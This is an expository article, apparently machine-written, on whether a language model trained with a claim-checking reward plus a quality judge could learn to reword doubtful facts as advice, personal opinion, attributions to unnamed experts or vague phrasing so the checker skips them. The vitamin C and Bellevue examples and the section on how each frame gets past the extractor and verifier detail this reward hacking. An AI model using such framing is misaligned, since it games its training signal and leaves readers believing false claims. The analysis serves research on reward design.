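# Rephrasing Factual Claims as Opinion or Unverifiable Statements to Evade Claim Checking

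## How long answers are rewarded by checking their claims

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write fluent but false statements, known as hallucinations. One way to reduce these is to train the model on a fact-checking score. Software splits an answer into factual claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and computes the score from the results. Advice, opinion and style can't be checked this way, so a second, more lenient scorer covers them by rating the answer as a whole. A model might therefore evade the fact-check by rewording a doubtful claim as advice or opinion. Whether training produces this behaviour depends a good deal on how the scoring works.

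### Reward and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that comes after a model has learned to produce text. The model answers a set of questions, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses a version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question (four, in the paper's runs), and the algorithm weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average. If the four rewards are 0.81, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.49, the average is 0.65, so training pushes the model towards the 0.81 answer with a weight of 0.16 and away from the 0.49 answer with the same weight.

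The algorithm receives only these numbers, so any wording that reliably goes with higher numbers tends to become more common, whether or not anyone wanted it. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes the harmful form of this, usually called overoptimisation, in which the model earns a high reward through quirks of the reward function that have little to do with the intended behaviour. The common remedy is a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which limits how much the model can change but doesn't separate useful changes from exploits.

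For math problems and code, the reward is fairly easy to trust, because a program can compare the final result with the known one or run the code and check the output. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) contrasts these deterministic verifiers with the usual method for open-ended requests, where developers collect human preferences between answers and train a separate reward model to predict them. In the experiments of *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), gains on open-ended tasks required a reward model, while training with a verifier plateaued regardless of the prompts.

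Neither method works well for long factual answers. A model asked "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" may produce dozens of statements about dates, buildings and people, some right and some wrong, and there is no answer key. A reward model could grade the text, but Chen and colleagues argue that even the best language models hallucinate too much to judge such answers reliably. People can judge them, but it takes a long time. Tian and colleagues cite an earlier study in which professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes per biography, at a cost of about $2,000 for 505 biographies. At that rate, people would need more than 2,000 hours to check the answers for a single training run by Chen and colleagues, which used roughly 3,900 questions with four answers each.

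Researchers have automated the checking. In 2023, Tian and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt, scored each answer by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. They fixed the pairs before training began. Chen and colleagues instead scored new answers throughout training, which became practical once they cut the checking time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds.

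### The claim checker, step by step

A claim checker extracts factual claims from an answer, searches for evidence on each and gives a verdict. Chen and colleagues sped up VeriScore, a claim checker that Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024, *VERISCORE*) built to measure the accuracy of finished answers. VeriScore is still a standard measure, and Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) use it as their main metric in *Only Say What You Know*.

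**Extraction.** A language model lists the claims in each sentence of the answer, one sentence at a time. It also gets the question, up to three preceding sentences and one following sentence, so that it can replace "he" or "the hospital" with a name. Each claim should describe a single event or state and make sense on its own. In one worked example from the instructions, a sentence about the sweet potato's "large, starchy, sweet-tasting tuberous roots" becomes five claims, one for each property and one for the use of the roots as a vegetable. If a sentence has nothing to check, the model outputs "No verifiable claim" and the sentence is dropped. Song and colleagues instruct the model to ignore advice, fiction and subjective opinion.

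There is a good reason for VeriScore to leave out unverifiable statements. Two earlier checkers, FActScore and SAFE, tried to extract everything, even a comparison between a plant pigment and a superhero's cape. A search can't confirm a simile, so a model could lose marks for a harmless one. When three annotators compared lists of claims from VeriScore and SAFE, they preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. Leaving these statements out seems right for grading finished answers, but when the same checker supplies a training reward, the omission also gives the model a kind of statement that is never fact-checked.

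To find evidence, the software sends each claim to Google as a query and keeps the title, link and short snippet of up to ten results. It does not read the full pages.

A language model then compares the claim with the snippets. The claim counts as supported only if the snippets support every part of it and none contradicts any part. Otherwise it is contradicted or inconclusive, and Song and colleagues label both outcomes "unsupported". They had noticed that contradiction was rare. Of 320 claims labelled by hand, 55% were supported, 2.8% were contradicted and about 42% were inconclusive.

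"Unsupported" therefore mostly means "not found", which is a much weaker finding than "false". Song and colleagues rechecked 15 of the inconclusive claims. Two were too vague to verify, and reading the full web page settled only one. Further searching on the other twelve found weak evidence against one and nothing decisive on the rest. A true but obscure detail can thus be penalized as much as an invented one, which discourages models from stating hard-to-find claims outright even when they are true.

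**Score.** Let T be the number of claims extracted from an answer and F the number that the evidence supports. Precision is the share of extracted claims that the evidence supports:

precision = F / T

Precision alone would give full marks to an answer with one correct claim, so Song and colleagues add a measure of how much the answer contains. True recall would be the share of all the relevant facts that the answer includes, but nobody has a list of all the relevant facts. They use a fixed target K instead, set for each type of question at the median number of claims that a range of models produced:

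recall = F / K, with a ceiling of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Luo and colleagues call the precision term factuality and the recall term helpfulness. "Helpfulness" is a generous name, since the recall term only counts supported claims up to a ceiling.

K was 21 for questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Three imaginary answers to such a question would score as follows.

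| Answer | Claims extracted (T) | Supported (F) | Precision | Recall | F1@21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Long and loose | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The long answer scores highest despite containing sixteen unsupported claims. Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs and say it is debatable whether longer answers should always score higher. Training a model to maximise F1@K would teach it the same preference for length.

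### Why a quality judge comes in

Chen and colleagues found that they couldn't simply use the checker's output as the reward. If precision is the only target, a model can learn to write less, because one correct fact has the same perfect precision as fifty correct facts and is far easier to produce. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Baidu, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise criticise earlier methods for focusing narrowly on precision, which they say leads models to favour conservative responses.

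Rewarding the number of supported claims discourages overly short answers but not irrelevant ones. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The checker gave the answer a high score, though a reader would have learned almost nothing about Wildes. In the extreme case, a model could answer every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article.

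No claim checker of this design can catch that, because it tests claims against the world and never against the question. Hence the quality judge, a model or person that scores the answer as a whole. A reward that adds a quality judge's score to a claim-checking score is a two-part reward. The version that Chen and colleagues use is

reward = F/(T+1) + λ·log(1+F) + μ·W

where F and T are again the supported and extracted claims, and W is 1 if the quality judge finds the answer better than a reference answer and 0 if not. (An answer in the wrong format gets −1 whatever it contains.) The constants λ and μ set the weight of each addition.

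F/(T+1) is precision with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero when extraction finds no claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, an independent attempt to reproduce five methods of this kind, that the added 1 also makes the term rise with the number of claims at equal precision. This is because the term equals precision multiplied by T/(T+1). A single supported claim earns 0.50, four out of four earn 0.80 and fifty out of fifty earn 0.98. An answer from which the checker extracts no claims earns 0 on this term.

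The logarithm adds a bonus for detail that grows more slowly as the number of supported claims rises. Chen and colleagues set λ to 0 for their main model, which removes this bonus, and set μ to 0.1. The ordinary answer in the table, with 15 of 20 claims supported, would then get 15/21, or 0.71, from the checker, plus 0.1 if the quality judge preferred it to the reference. At that length, turning one unsupported claim into a supported one adds 1/21, or just under 0.05, so the judge's preference adds about as much as two such corrections. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so when two of them have similar claim scores, the judge's 0.1 can decide which one training favours.

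The judge is the model as it was before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. It first writes its own answer to the question as a reference, then picks the better of the two answers. Chen and colleagues instructed it that its judgement need not focus on factuality and that it should not try to verify any facts in either answer. This is a sensible division of labour, because the claim checker already covers facts and a small language model with no search engine would be bad at checking them. But it also means that if a statement is not extracted as a claim, no later step is supposed to check whether it is true.

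Li and colleagues use a similar structure, but they replace live web search with a checklist of facts verified in advance and a small model that estimates whether each claim is true. The weights on their claim-based terms sum to 1. They add a general quality score from a preference-trained reward model, with a weight of 0.1, and adjustments for length and format. They say the general score is meant to keep answers readable and to human taste. A reward model of this sort isn't instructed to ignore facts, so it might penalize an obvious falsehood, but it doesn't fact-check answers.

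### One answer, two scorers

An invented answer to the Bellevue question shows which statements VeriScore would extract for checking and which it would skip. The facts in it follow the sample answers that Chen and colleagues print. Its statements were sorted by hand using VeriScore's extraction instructions, so a real run might sort some of them differently.

| Sentence in the answer | Claims extracted | Scored by |
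|---|---|---|
| Bellevue is a hospital on First Avenue in Manhattan. | It is a hospital; it stands on First Avenue in Manhattan | Claim checker and quality judge |
| It began in 1736 as an almshouse. | It began in 1736 as an almshouse | Claim checker and quality judge |
| Its emergency department receives over 170,000 visits a year. | The department receives over 170,000 visits a year | Claim checker and quality judge |
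| Few hospitals have a more moving history. | None | Quality judge only |
| If you go, bring a list of your medicines. | None | Quality judge only |

The quality judge reads all five sentences, but it is the only scorer for the last two. The remainder is everything that claim extraction leaves out. Here T is 4, and the doubtful claim is the number of visits, which Chen and colleagues identify as a hallucination in the untrained model's answer. If the evidence supports only the other three claims, the first term of the reward is 3/5, or 0.60.

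A model that had learned to treat the figure as doubtful could drop it. The first term would rise to 3/4, and the reader would lose nothing of value. The reward is meant to produce this behaviour, and the trained model in the paper's sample did much the same when it kept the statement that the emergency department is among the busiest in the city but left out the number.

The model could also replace the third sentence with one in the style of the fifth, saying that anyone going to Bellevue should allow for a wait because well over a hundred thousand other people visit every year. The reader would come away believing roughly the same thing as before. If claim extraction treats this as advice, T falls to 3, just as it would if the model had dropped the claim, and the quality judge has instructions not to verify the new sentence. Can a model trained on a two-part reward learn to move content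 out of the checked claims and into the remainder in this way?

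## What counts as recasting a factual claim

The Bellevue sentence reworded as advice is an example of recasting because it meets three conditions. Readers still take in the claim, which here is the number of visits. The claim checker could have tested it as a bare claim, meaning one stated outright as fact with no framing words. The added words, called the frame, keep the checker from testing it.

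A sentence counts as a recast claim only if all three conditions hold. These conditions concern the reader and the checker as much as the sentence, so a recast claim under a checker that skips advice can be an ordinary claim under one that checks it.

The definition doesn't require intent, because a wording that earns higher rewards can spread through training whether or not the model has anything like a plan to avoid the checker. Intent also can't be read from a sentence, whereas it's possible to find out what readers believe and which claims the checker extracted. Without an intent requirement, the definition also covers many innocent sentences. People often give advice with no fact-checker in mind, so a single recast sentence is very weak evidence about the model that wrote it. A steady increase in such sentences during training would be stronger evidence.

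### The running example: vitamin C and colds

The Bellevue figure is hard to work with because there is little evidence on it. There is far more on the claim "Taking vitamin C every day prevents colds". Public interest in that claim rose sharply in 1970, when Linus Pauling, who had won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, published a book on vitamin C and the common cold. Researchers then ran more than two dozen new trials.

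Hemilä and Chalker (2013), in *Vitamin C for preventing and treating the common cold*, pooled the placebo-controlled trials that gave at least 0.2 grams a day for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They measured prevention with the risk ratio, which is the share of people on vitamin C who caught at least one cold divided by the same share among people on placebo. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Across trials in the general community, with 10,708 participants, the ratio was 0.97, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.00. So if 500 of every 1,000 people on placebo caught a cold, about 485 of every 1,000 on vitamin C would too. Hemilä and Chalker concluded that routine supplements are not justified. Larger doses don't seem to work any better, since an earlier analysis of the six largest trials that gave at least 1 gram a day found a ratio of 0.99.

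Some narrower claims have better support. In five small trials with 598 marathon runners, skiers and soldiers on subarctic exercises, vitamin C roughly halved the risk of a cold (risk ratio 0.48). Regular use also shortened colds, by 8% in adults and 14% in children, although starting vitamin C after symptoms appeared had no consistent effect. Some evidence also points to prevention in one ordinary population. Four trials in British males found about 30% fewer colds, which Hemilä and Chalker attribute to low vitamin C in the British diet. *Are the UK's vitamin C recommendations evidence-based?* defends this result but reports that a senior member of the panel behind the British recommendations suspected statistical and selection bias.

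"Taking vitamin C every day prevents colds" is false as a general statement to an ordinary reader, and a claim checker with decent search results should mark it unsupported.

### Four ways to recast it

| Frame | Recast sentence | What the writer could say it was |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | I'd take vitamin C daily to stay clear of colds. | A description of what the writer would do |
| Personal opinion | I feel vitamin C is what keeps colds away. | A report of a feeling |
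| Unnamed experts | Many doctors say daily vitamin C prevents colds. | A report of what other people say |
| Vagueness | Vitamin C can support your resilience in the cold season. | A general remark that promises nothing definite |

Unwrapping is rewriting a framed sentence as the bare claim it conveys. The sentence about doctors is easy to unwrap because it contains the bare claim almost word for word. The opinion unwraps to a slightly stronger claim than the original, that vitamin C is *the* thing that keeps colds away. The advice conveys the claim through its stated purpose. "I'd take vitamin C daily" could be about scurvy, but "to stay clear of colds" makes sense as a reason only if vitamin C prevents them.

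"Can support your resilience" is harder to translate into a factual claim. It could mean fewer colds, which the trials contradict for most people, or shorter colds, which they support, or nothing in particular. A writer who is challenged can always say they meant shorter colds. But a reader deciding whether to buy a bottle in October will probably think of fewer colds, and if so, the sentence has conveyed the false claim.

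Which of the four sentences a checker skips depends on its design. VeriScore excludes advice and subjective opinion, so it should skip the sentences with "I'd take" and "I feel". Whether a checker skips the other two depends more on how it handles attributed and vague statements.

### What recasting is not

A model with low confidence in the vitamin C claim can handle it in several other ways, some of which the reward is meant to encourage.

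An honest hedge tells the reader how uncertain the writer is and lowers the reader's confidence accordingly, as in "Some people take vitamin C to prevent colds, but I doubt that it works for most of them." This sentence also contains framing words, and a checker might well skip it. It differs from a recast claim because a recast claim leaves the reader still believing what it implies.

The model could leave the claim out. As with the Bellevue figure, the claim checker gives the same result for omission and successful recasting. But only omission keeps the reader from forming the false belief, so we can't tell from a rise in precision alone which of the two a model has learned.

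Padding is a cruder way to raise the score. The model keeps the false claim and adds unrequested true statements, such as that oranges contain vitamin C and that vitamin C's chemical name is ascorbic acid. If the evidence supports three of an answer's four claims, four such additions raise precision from 3/4 to 7/8. The immigration-law facts in the answer about Leon Wildes were padding. Padding makes the unsupported claim a smaller share of the total but doesn't hide it, because the checker still extracts the claim and marks it unsupported.

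Finally, the model could offer a real opinion, such as "Chewable vitamin C tablets taste horrible." Removing any "I think" from such a statement still leaves a matter of taste that no search could settle, so the checker can skip it without missing a factual claim.

### Hard cases

Suppose a runner asks how to avoid falling ill around a marathon, and the model answers, "I'd take vitamin C in the weeks before the race to avoid a cold." Trials with runners, skiers and soldiers give this some support, but it is still recasting, because the definition doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. Whether a claim escaped the checker and whether it was false are separate facts, and it helps to count them separately. This also matters in practice because VeriScore can penalize obscure truths along with inventions, so a model trained on its verdicts could end up recasting both, while the harm to readers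 comes from the inventions.

Ordinary advice raises a related problem, since nearly all of it rests on some fact. "Bring a list of your medicines" implies that hospital staff will find the list useful. Under a strict reading of the definition, this counts as a recast claim if the implied fact is checkable and the reader comes away believing it. That result isn't absurd, because the implied fact is minor and few people would dispute it. Advice matters here when it conveys a specific claim that would have counted against the model if stated plainly.

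A frame may lower the reader's confidence only a little. Suppose a reader is 40% confident that daily vitamin C prevents colds. The bare claim would raise this to 80%, and "I feel vitamin C is what keeps colds away" raises it to 70%, so the frame has removed only a quarter of the effect. If the reader had ended at 45%, it would be more natural to call the sentence a hedge than a recast claim. There is no sharp line between the two, so anyone counting recast claims has to choose a cutoff. Lowering the reader's confidence also doesn't make a hedge honest by itself. If the model's own information makes the claim unlikely, a sentence that leaves the reader 60% confident still misinforms them.

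A sentence can't always be classified on its own, as attributions to named sources show. "Linus Pauling argued that vitamin C prevents colds" is historically true, and a checker that extracts it as a claim about Pauling can confirm it without testing whether vitamin C prevents colds. But a reader who sees a double Nobel laureate's name may also accept the medical claim, and then all three conditions hold for that claim even though the sentence passed a check. If the next sentence says that later trials did not support Pauling, readers no longer accept the medical claim, and the sentence about Pauling no longer counts as recasting.

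Making a claim less specific does not by itself count as recasting it. Calling Bellevue's emergency department "among the busiest in the city" gives less information than the visitor figure, but a checker can still verify the claim, so this is partial omission.

### Whether a framed sentence still commits the writer

Someone who wrote "I feel vitamin C is what keeps colds away" might reply, when shown the trials, that they never said it did. That reply would be unfair if they had left out "I feel". Benton and van Elswyk (2020) explain in *Hedged Assertion* that using a declarative sentence commits a speaker to the world being as the sentence describes it. The effect of hedging is less settled, and they ask whether a hedged assertion is a genuine assertion or some other kind of speech act.

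In *Parenthetical verbs*, the philosopher J. O. Urmson (1952) proposed an answer based on the grammar of verbs such as "believe", "suppose" and "guess". In the first person, these verbs can move around a sentence with hardly any change in meaning, so "I suppose vitamin C prevents colds" means much the same as "Vitamin C, I suppose, prevents colds". Phrases that describe a state of mind can't move in this way. A person can be miserable because a friend is unwell, but nobody says "He is, I am miserable, unwell." Urmson concluded that "I suppose" isn't used to describe the speaker's mind, and Freitag reads him the same way.

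A phrase such as "I believe" signals how the listener should take the rest of the sentence. The blog post *Grice and Urmson* (Speranza, 2012) reworks this argument. When someone says that it will rain tomorrow, listeners take them to be claiming that this is true, unless the setting shows otherwise, as when an actor says it on stage. Adding "I believe" weakens that claim but doesn't remove it. The verbs form a scale of reliability from "know" down to "guess", but even someone who guesses puts something forward as true. Urmson also applied the point to "I hear that he is ill", arguing that people wouldn't pass on the report in this way unless they accepted it. Speakers also imply that they have some grounds for what they say, however slight, so "no reason at all" is not an acceptable reply to "Why do you think so?"

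On this account, the writer of the "I feel" sentence has weakly claimed that vitamin C keeps colds away. The sentence about doctors fits less neatly, because Urmson confined his argument to the first person. *Parentheticality, assertion strength, and polarity*, a study in linguistics, examines sentences more like it, such as "The dean greeted the secretary, Jill said." The speaker of this sentence weakly implies that the greeting took place, but naming a source may reduce or even remove the speaker's responsibility for that claim. The advice is outside Urmson's group, so its writer's commitment has to come from the stated purpose. The vague sentence commits its writer to something, but it is hard to say what.

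Courts have faced the same excuse in libel cases. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an Ohio newspaper column about Michael Milkovich, a high school wrestling coach. After a brawl at a match, Milkovich testified at an official hearing and later in court. The columnist wrote that anyone who had attended the match knew in his heart that Milkovich had lied under oath. Milkovich sued, and the Ohio courts eventually threw out his case because they considered the column opinion.

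Seven of the nine justices disagreed, holding that the Constitution provides no separate exemption for whatever a writer labels as opinion. A person who says "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that they know facts showing that Jones told an untruth, and can damage his reputation as much as by saying "Jones is a liar". The Court contrasted this with the opinion that a mayor shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin, which nobody could prove false. This is nearly the distinction between a recast claim and a real opinion, and unwrapping gives the same results. Without "In my opinion", the statement about Jones can be checked against the record, while the one about the mayor is still a judgement.

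In a footnote to the ruling, the Court observed that "I think Jones lied" can be false either because the speaker doesn't really think so or because Jones didn't lie. A libel suit would ordinarily depend on whether Jones lied. Similarly, one can show that vitamin C doesn't prevent colds without working out whether a chatbot feels anything about vitamin C.

The ruling only partly applies here. It concerned damage to a person's reputation, and the Court decided only that a reasonable factfinder could take the column to accuse Milkovich of perjury. The Court also kept protection for exaggeration that no reasonable reader would take literally. In an earlier case, it had found that readers would understand "blackmail" as a colourful insult when it described a developer's tough negotiating.

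### Do readers discount opinions?

The best objection to this is that framing words may work as intended. Van Elswyk argues in *Hedged testimony* that hedging changes what a hearer is warranted in believing and reduces the speaker's responsibility. Urmson similarly thought that someone who hears "I think this is the right road" should follow the directions with some caution. If readers respond as Van Elswyk and Urmson think they should, the "I feel" sentence is a clumsy but fairly honest hedge. Training that pushed a model towards such sentences would then do some good, because the model would be marking its doubtful claims as doubtful.

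The Ohio Supreme Court relied on a version of this objection. In 1984 it ruled that the statements in the wrestling column were factual. Two years later, when the school superintendent sued over the same column, it ruled that they were opinion. It reasoned that even the most gullible reader would recognize the column as opinion from its heading, "TD Says", which used the columnist's initials, and that nobody expects a sports writer to know much about perjury. The U.S. Supreme Court later took the opposite view of the same text. Both courts relied on assumptions about how a reader would understand the column, and the Ohio court's assumption changed between its two rulings.

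Van Elswyk's argument concerns what hearers are entitled to believe, but they may well believe more. Of the four vitamin C sentences, the objection is most convincing for "I feel", which resembles the weaker verbs on Urmson's scale. "I'd take vitamin C daily" contains no word of doubt, and a reader could take it as confidence, because people don't usually recommend what they think is useless. "Many doctors say" invokes the authority of a profession and might persuade more people than the bare claim.

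A reader who had seen thousands of answers from one model could perhaps learn that its advice tends to hide weak claims, and discount it. Most people see far fewer answers, and they also see the same wording in good advice.

There is some evidence that politicians can speak from belief without losing credibility. In *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts*, Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2022) distinguish "belief-speaking", which expresses the speaker's beliefs and feelings without regard to factual accuracy, from "truth-seeking", which looks for accurate information and updates beliefs on it. They note that parts of the public see politicians who speak their mind as honest even when the evidence doesn't support them. In polls at various points in Donald Trump's presidency, around 75% of Republicans called him honest, while *Washington Post* fact-checkers counted more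 than 30,000 false or misleading statements over the same presidency. But people can call a politician honest without believing each statement, and many of those polled already supported Trump.

In the main study, Lasser and colleagues collected about 4.5 million tweets by members of the U.S. Congress from 2011 to 2022 and scored each for its similarity to two lists of 37 keywords, one for belief-speaking and one for truth-seeking. To judge the websites the tweets linked to, they used trustworthiness ratings out of 100 from NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites. Among Republicans, a 10% increase in belief-speaking went with a 12.8-point drop in the quality of the linked sources. There was no such relationship among Democrats. In both parties, more truth-seeking language went with better sources.

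Among Republicans, the language of belief and poor sourcing tended to occur together, as one would expect if such language is sometimes used in place of evidence. The result for Democrats shows that the wording alone doesn't indicate a weak claim. The keyword scores also separate fact from opinion only roughly. When Lasser and colleagues tried them on *New York Times* articles, opinion pieces scored highest on belief-speaking, as expected, but science articles scored higher than politics articles.

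None of this measures how much an ordinary reader discounts "I feel" or "I'd take" in a chatbot's answer. Readers may know that the chatbot has never had a cold or swallowed a tablet. Some may treat its "I'd take" as a mannerism and accept the advice at face value, and others may trust it less for pretending. Comparing what people believe after reading the same claim with and without the framing would show which reaction is more common, and the answer could easily differ between frames.

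## How each kind of rephrasing gets past the checker

A frame affects the reward only if it changes what the claim checker does, regardless of how readers interpret it. Wording can matter at each of VeriScore's three steps. The extractor, the language model that lists the claims, may skip the sentence. The search may return different evidence. The verifier, the language model that gives the verdict, may test a different claim from the one readers understand.

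Suppose a checker extracts ten claims from an answer about colds and the evidence supports eight of them, so precision is 8/10, or 0.80. One of the two unsupported claims is the plain statement "Taking vitamin C every day prevents colds". Precision can change if the model rephrases that statement as an opinion or as something that can't be verified.

### Advice and personal opinion

The extractor should skip "I'd take vitamin C daily to stay clear of colds". Song and colleagues tell it to leave out stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, subjective statements, suggestions, advice and instructions. The sentence fits at least two of these categories. It is a suggestion, and "I'd" is short for "I would", while the instructions list "would be" as a typical sign of a hypothetical. The extractor should also skip "I feel vitamin C is what keeps colds away", as a subjective statement. In both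 cases it should write "No verifiable claim", so the checker runs no search and gives no verdict. The number of extracted claims falls from ten to nine while the number of supported claims stays at eight, so precision rises to 0.89. Only the quality judge now scores the sentence, as part of the remainder.

This extractor routinely skips sentences. Song and colleagues trained an open-weight version on examples produced by GPT-4, after discarding half of those in which GPT-4 had found nothing to check. Such examples still made up 31,819 of the remaining 99,592. Many came from short stories and personal anecdotes, where skipping is correct.

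SAFE, the earlier checker that extracted everything, shows why the rule is useful. Its lists included "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". From a teenager's post about a geometry test, it extracted that the writer was in ninth grade and had never been great at math, while VeriScore extracted nothing from the same post. These statements may well be true, but no web search will confirm them, so it is fair to leave them out.

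The rule classifies sentences by type, so it treats "I am 1000% better," which has no public fact to check it against, the same as "I feel vitamin C is what keeps colds away," which can be checked against dozens of trials. The extraction instructions don't require the extractor to distinguish between them.

Not all advice gets through, because an extractor can lift a fact out of a mixed sentence. VeriScore's instructions include an example sentence that quotes a remark by the basketball player Kevin Garnett and then speculates that NBA history might have gone differently had he played elsewhere. The answer given there keeps the fact that Garnett made the remark and drops the speculation. A careful extractor would also find a claim in the Bellevue advice to allow for a wait "because well over a hundred thousand other people visit every year", since the words after "because" form a complete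 factual statement with a number in it. "To stay clear of colds" only names a purpose, so the extractor would have to write a checkable claim itself.

Extractors also make the opposite mistake and pick out statements that can't be checked. When Song and colleagues ran VeriScore on short stories, it extracted very few claims, but about 29% of those from GPT-4o's stories were impossible to verify or falsify. So an "I feel" sentence will sometimes reach the search step by mistake. Training can still reinforce this phrasing if it avoids extraction often enough to raise the average reward.

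The human evaluation of VeriScore's extractor doesn't show how often that happens. The annotators who preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's were comparing claims extracted from Reddit posts, Wikipedia articles, web pages and chatbot answers. Nobody had written those texts or trained the chatbots with VeriScore in mind, so the texts contain the usual share of opinions, for the usual reasons.

### Extractors that learn to skip opinions

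VeriScore dates from 2024, but the exclusion is still common. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that do financial research, leaves out forecasts, opinions, recommendations and disclaimers. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study of the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, leaves out anything generic, normative, speculative, promotional, advisory or subjective. Both use extraction to grade finished text, where the exclusion does little harm. It would be riskier in a training reward, especially in finance, where a forecast or recommendation is often what the client wants.

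Some researchers go further and train the extractor itself to avoid opinions. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, used GRPO to train a small Llama model to split sentences into claims. A larger model grades each extracted claim against a five-item checklist. Four items are weighted: whether the claim is enough to find the right evidence (0.40), whether it names everything explicitly (0.30), whether it keeps necessary qualifiers (0.15) and whether it adds nothing (0.15). Under the remaining item, "Complete Verifiable", a claim scores zero regardless of the other items if it is not a single complete sentence making one verifiable statement. The grader's instructions explicitly rule out opinions, vague descriptions and evaluative language.

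One such claim reduces the checklist score for the whole output to zero, because that score is the geometric mean of the claims' scores (the nth root of the product of n scores), and a single zero makes the product zero. An extractor that lists three flawless claims and one opinion therefore gets the same checklist score as one that lists four opinions. The checklist also has no item for missing claims, so an extractor that is unsure about a framed sentence does better on the checklist by leaving it out.

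Another part of the reward counteracts this by comparing the verdict on the extracted claims with a known label for the original sentence, so an extractor that drops the false half of a sentence can score lower on that part. But the roughly 2,300 training examples came from chatbot-written biographies, and Song and colleagues observe that texts of this kind rarely go beyond introducing people and events, so they provide little advice or opinion to train on.

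This gate trains the extractor, which Magomere and colleagues don't use to reward a model that writes answers. Their method seems to work well for checking finished text. Its macro-F1, a measure that gives supported and unsupported verdicts equal weight, averaged 71.75% across six tests, against 69.76% for VeriScore's prompt on the same base model. But if a developer used this extractor in a two-part reward, the answering model would be scored by a checker trained to skip opinions.

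### Unnamed experts

"Many doctors say daily vitamin C prevents colds" attributes the claim to doctors instead of wording it as the writer's opinion. Extractors tend to keep this sentence because what doctors say is checkable. Magomere and colleagues instruct their extractor to treat "X says Y" as a verifiable fact about speech, even if Y is speculative. They exclude speculation without a source, so adding a source is enough to get a guess extracted as a factual claim. *AgenticFinBench* also counts a source attribution as a claim in its own right.

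Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, sensibly argue that extraction should respect entailment, so that if the source text is true, the extracted claims must be true as well. Many doctors could say that vitamin C prevents colds even if it doesn't, so an extractor that shortened "Many doctors say vitamin C prevents colds" to "Vitamin C prevents colds" would break this rule. Dropping the attribution would also cause an answer that correctly says Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre of the universe to be marked false.

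A search for what many doctors say will probably return some pages on the trials and some in which a doctor recommends vitamin C. If the verifier checks only whether doctors say it, the pages with recommendations may be enough for it to mark the claim supported. The answer would then have nine supported claims out of ten, for a precision of 0.90.

That is slightly more than the 0.89 the model would get by leaving the claim out. The attribution also adds a supported claim, which raises any part of the score that rewards detail. An attribution can therefore turn a penalty into a gain, while advice and opinion can at most remove the penalty. Amatya and colleagues call true statements that earn reward without addressing the question "filler claims", such as the immigration-law facts in the answer about Leon Wildes. If someone asks what prevents colds, a true report of what some doctors say is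 similar to filler, but it also leaves the reader with a false belief.

The loophole may not always work. VeriScore's verdict rule requires the evidence to support every part of a claim, and a part needn't be a full statement. For example, Song and colleagues divide a sentence about Nvidia's founding into the founding, the year and the place. They don't say whether the content of reported speech counts as a part. If the verifier treats it as one, the trials count against the sentence about doctors just as they do against the bare claim.

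The word "many" could also be a problem, because a search may turn up only three doctors who recommend vitamin C, which hardly shows that many do. In one version of the verifier's instructions, a claim is inconclusive if it mentions a person or thing that can't be identified, such as "Emily" or "a book", and a strict verifier could treat "many doctors" the same way. Naming a source, such as Linus Pauling, avoids this problem.

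Finally, the extractor might remove the frame by accident. Song and colleagues found that their open-weight extractor sometimes dropped small words, as when "Summarily laying off workers" became "Laying off workers". If it dropped "many doctors say", the bare claim would go to the search. Neither they nor Magomere and colleagues tested how often attributed claims pass only because of the attribution, so it is unclear how often this rephrasing works.

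### Vagueness

"Vitamin C can support your resilience in the cold season" is the hardest of the four to predict, because an extractor might or might not pick it out as a claim.

There are some reasons to think the extractor won't extract a claim from the vitamin C sentence. VeriScore's instructions tell it to focus on named entities and numbers, and the sentence has neither apart from vitamin C itself. In one of VeriScore's worked examples, someone asks how trees know when to stop growing and gets the reply "Ah yes, tomatoes, this is a big problem with tomato plants." The correct output is "No verifiable claim", although a botanist could presumably say whether tomato plants have this problem. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* more explicitly instructs the extractor not to extract a claim from a statement that has several plausible readings if the text doesn't settle which one is meant. "Support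 your resilience" could mean fewer colds or shorter ones, so the extractor should skip it under this rule.

On the other hand, VeriScore has extracted some very vague claims. Song and colleagues list "Martha had passed away", which doesn't identify Martha, and "Germany is maintaining its competitive edge in a rapidly changing global landscape". A sentence about resilience in the cold season would fit among these examples.

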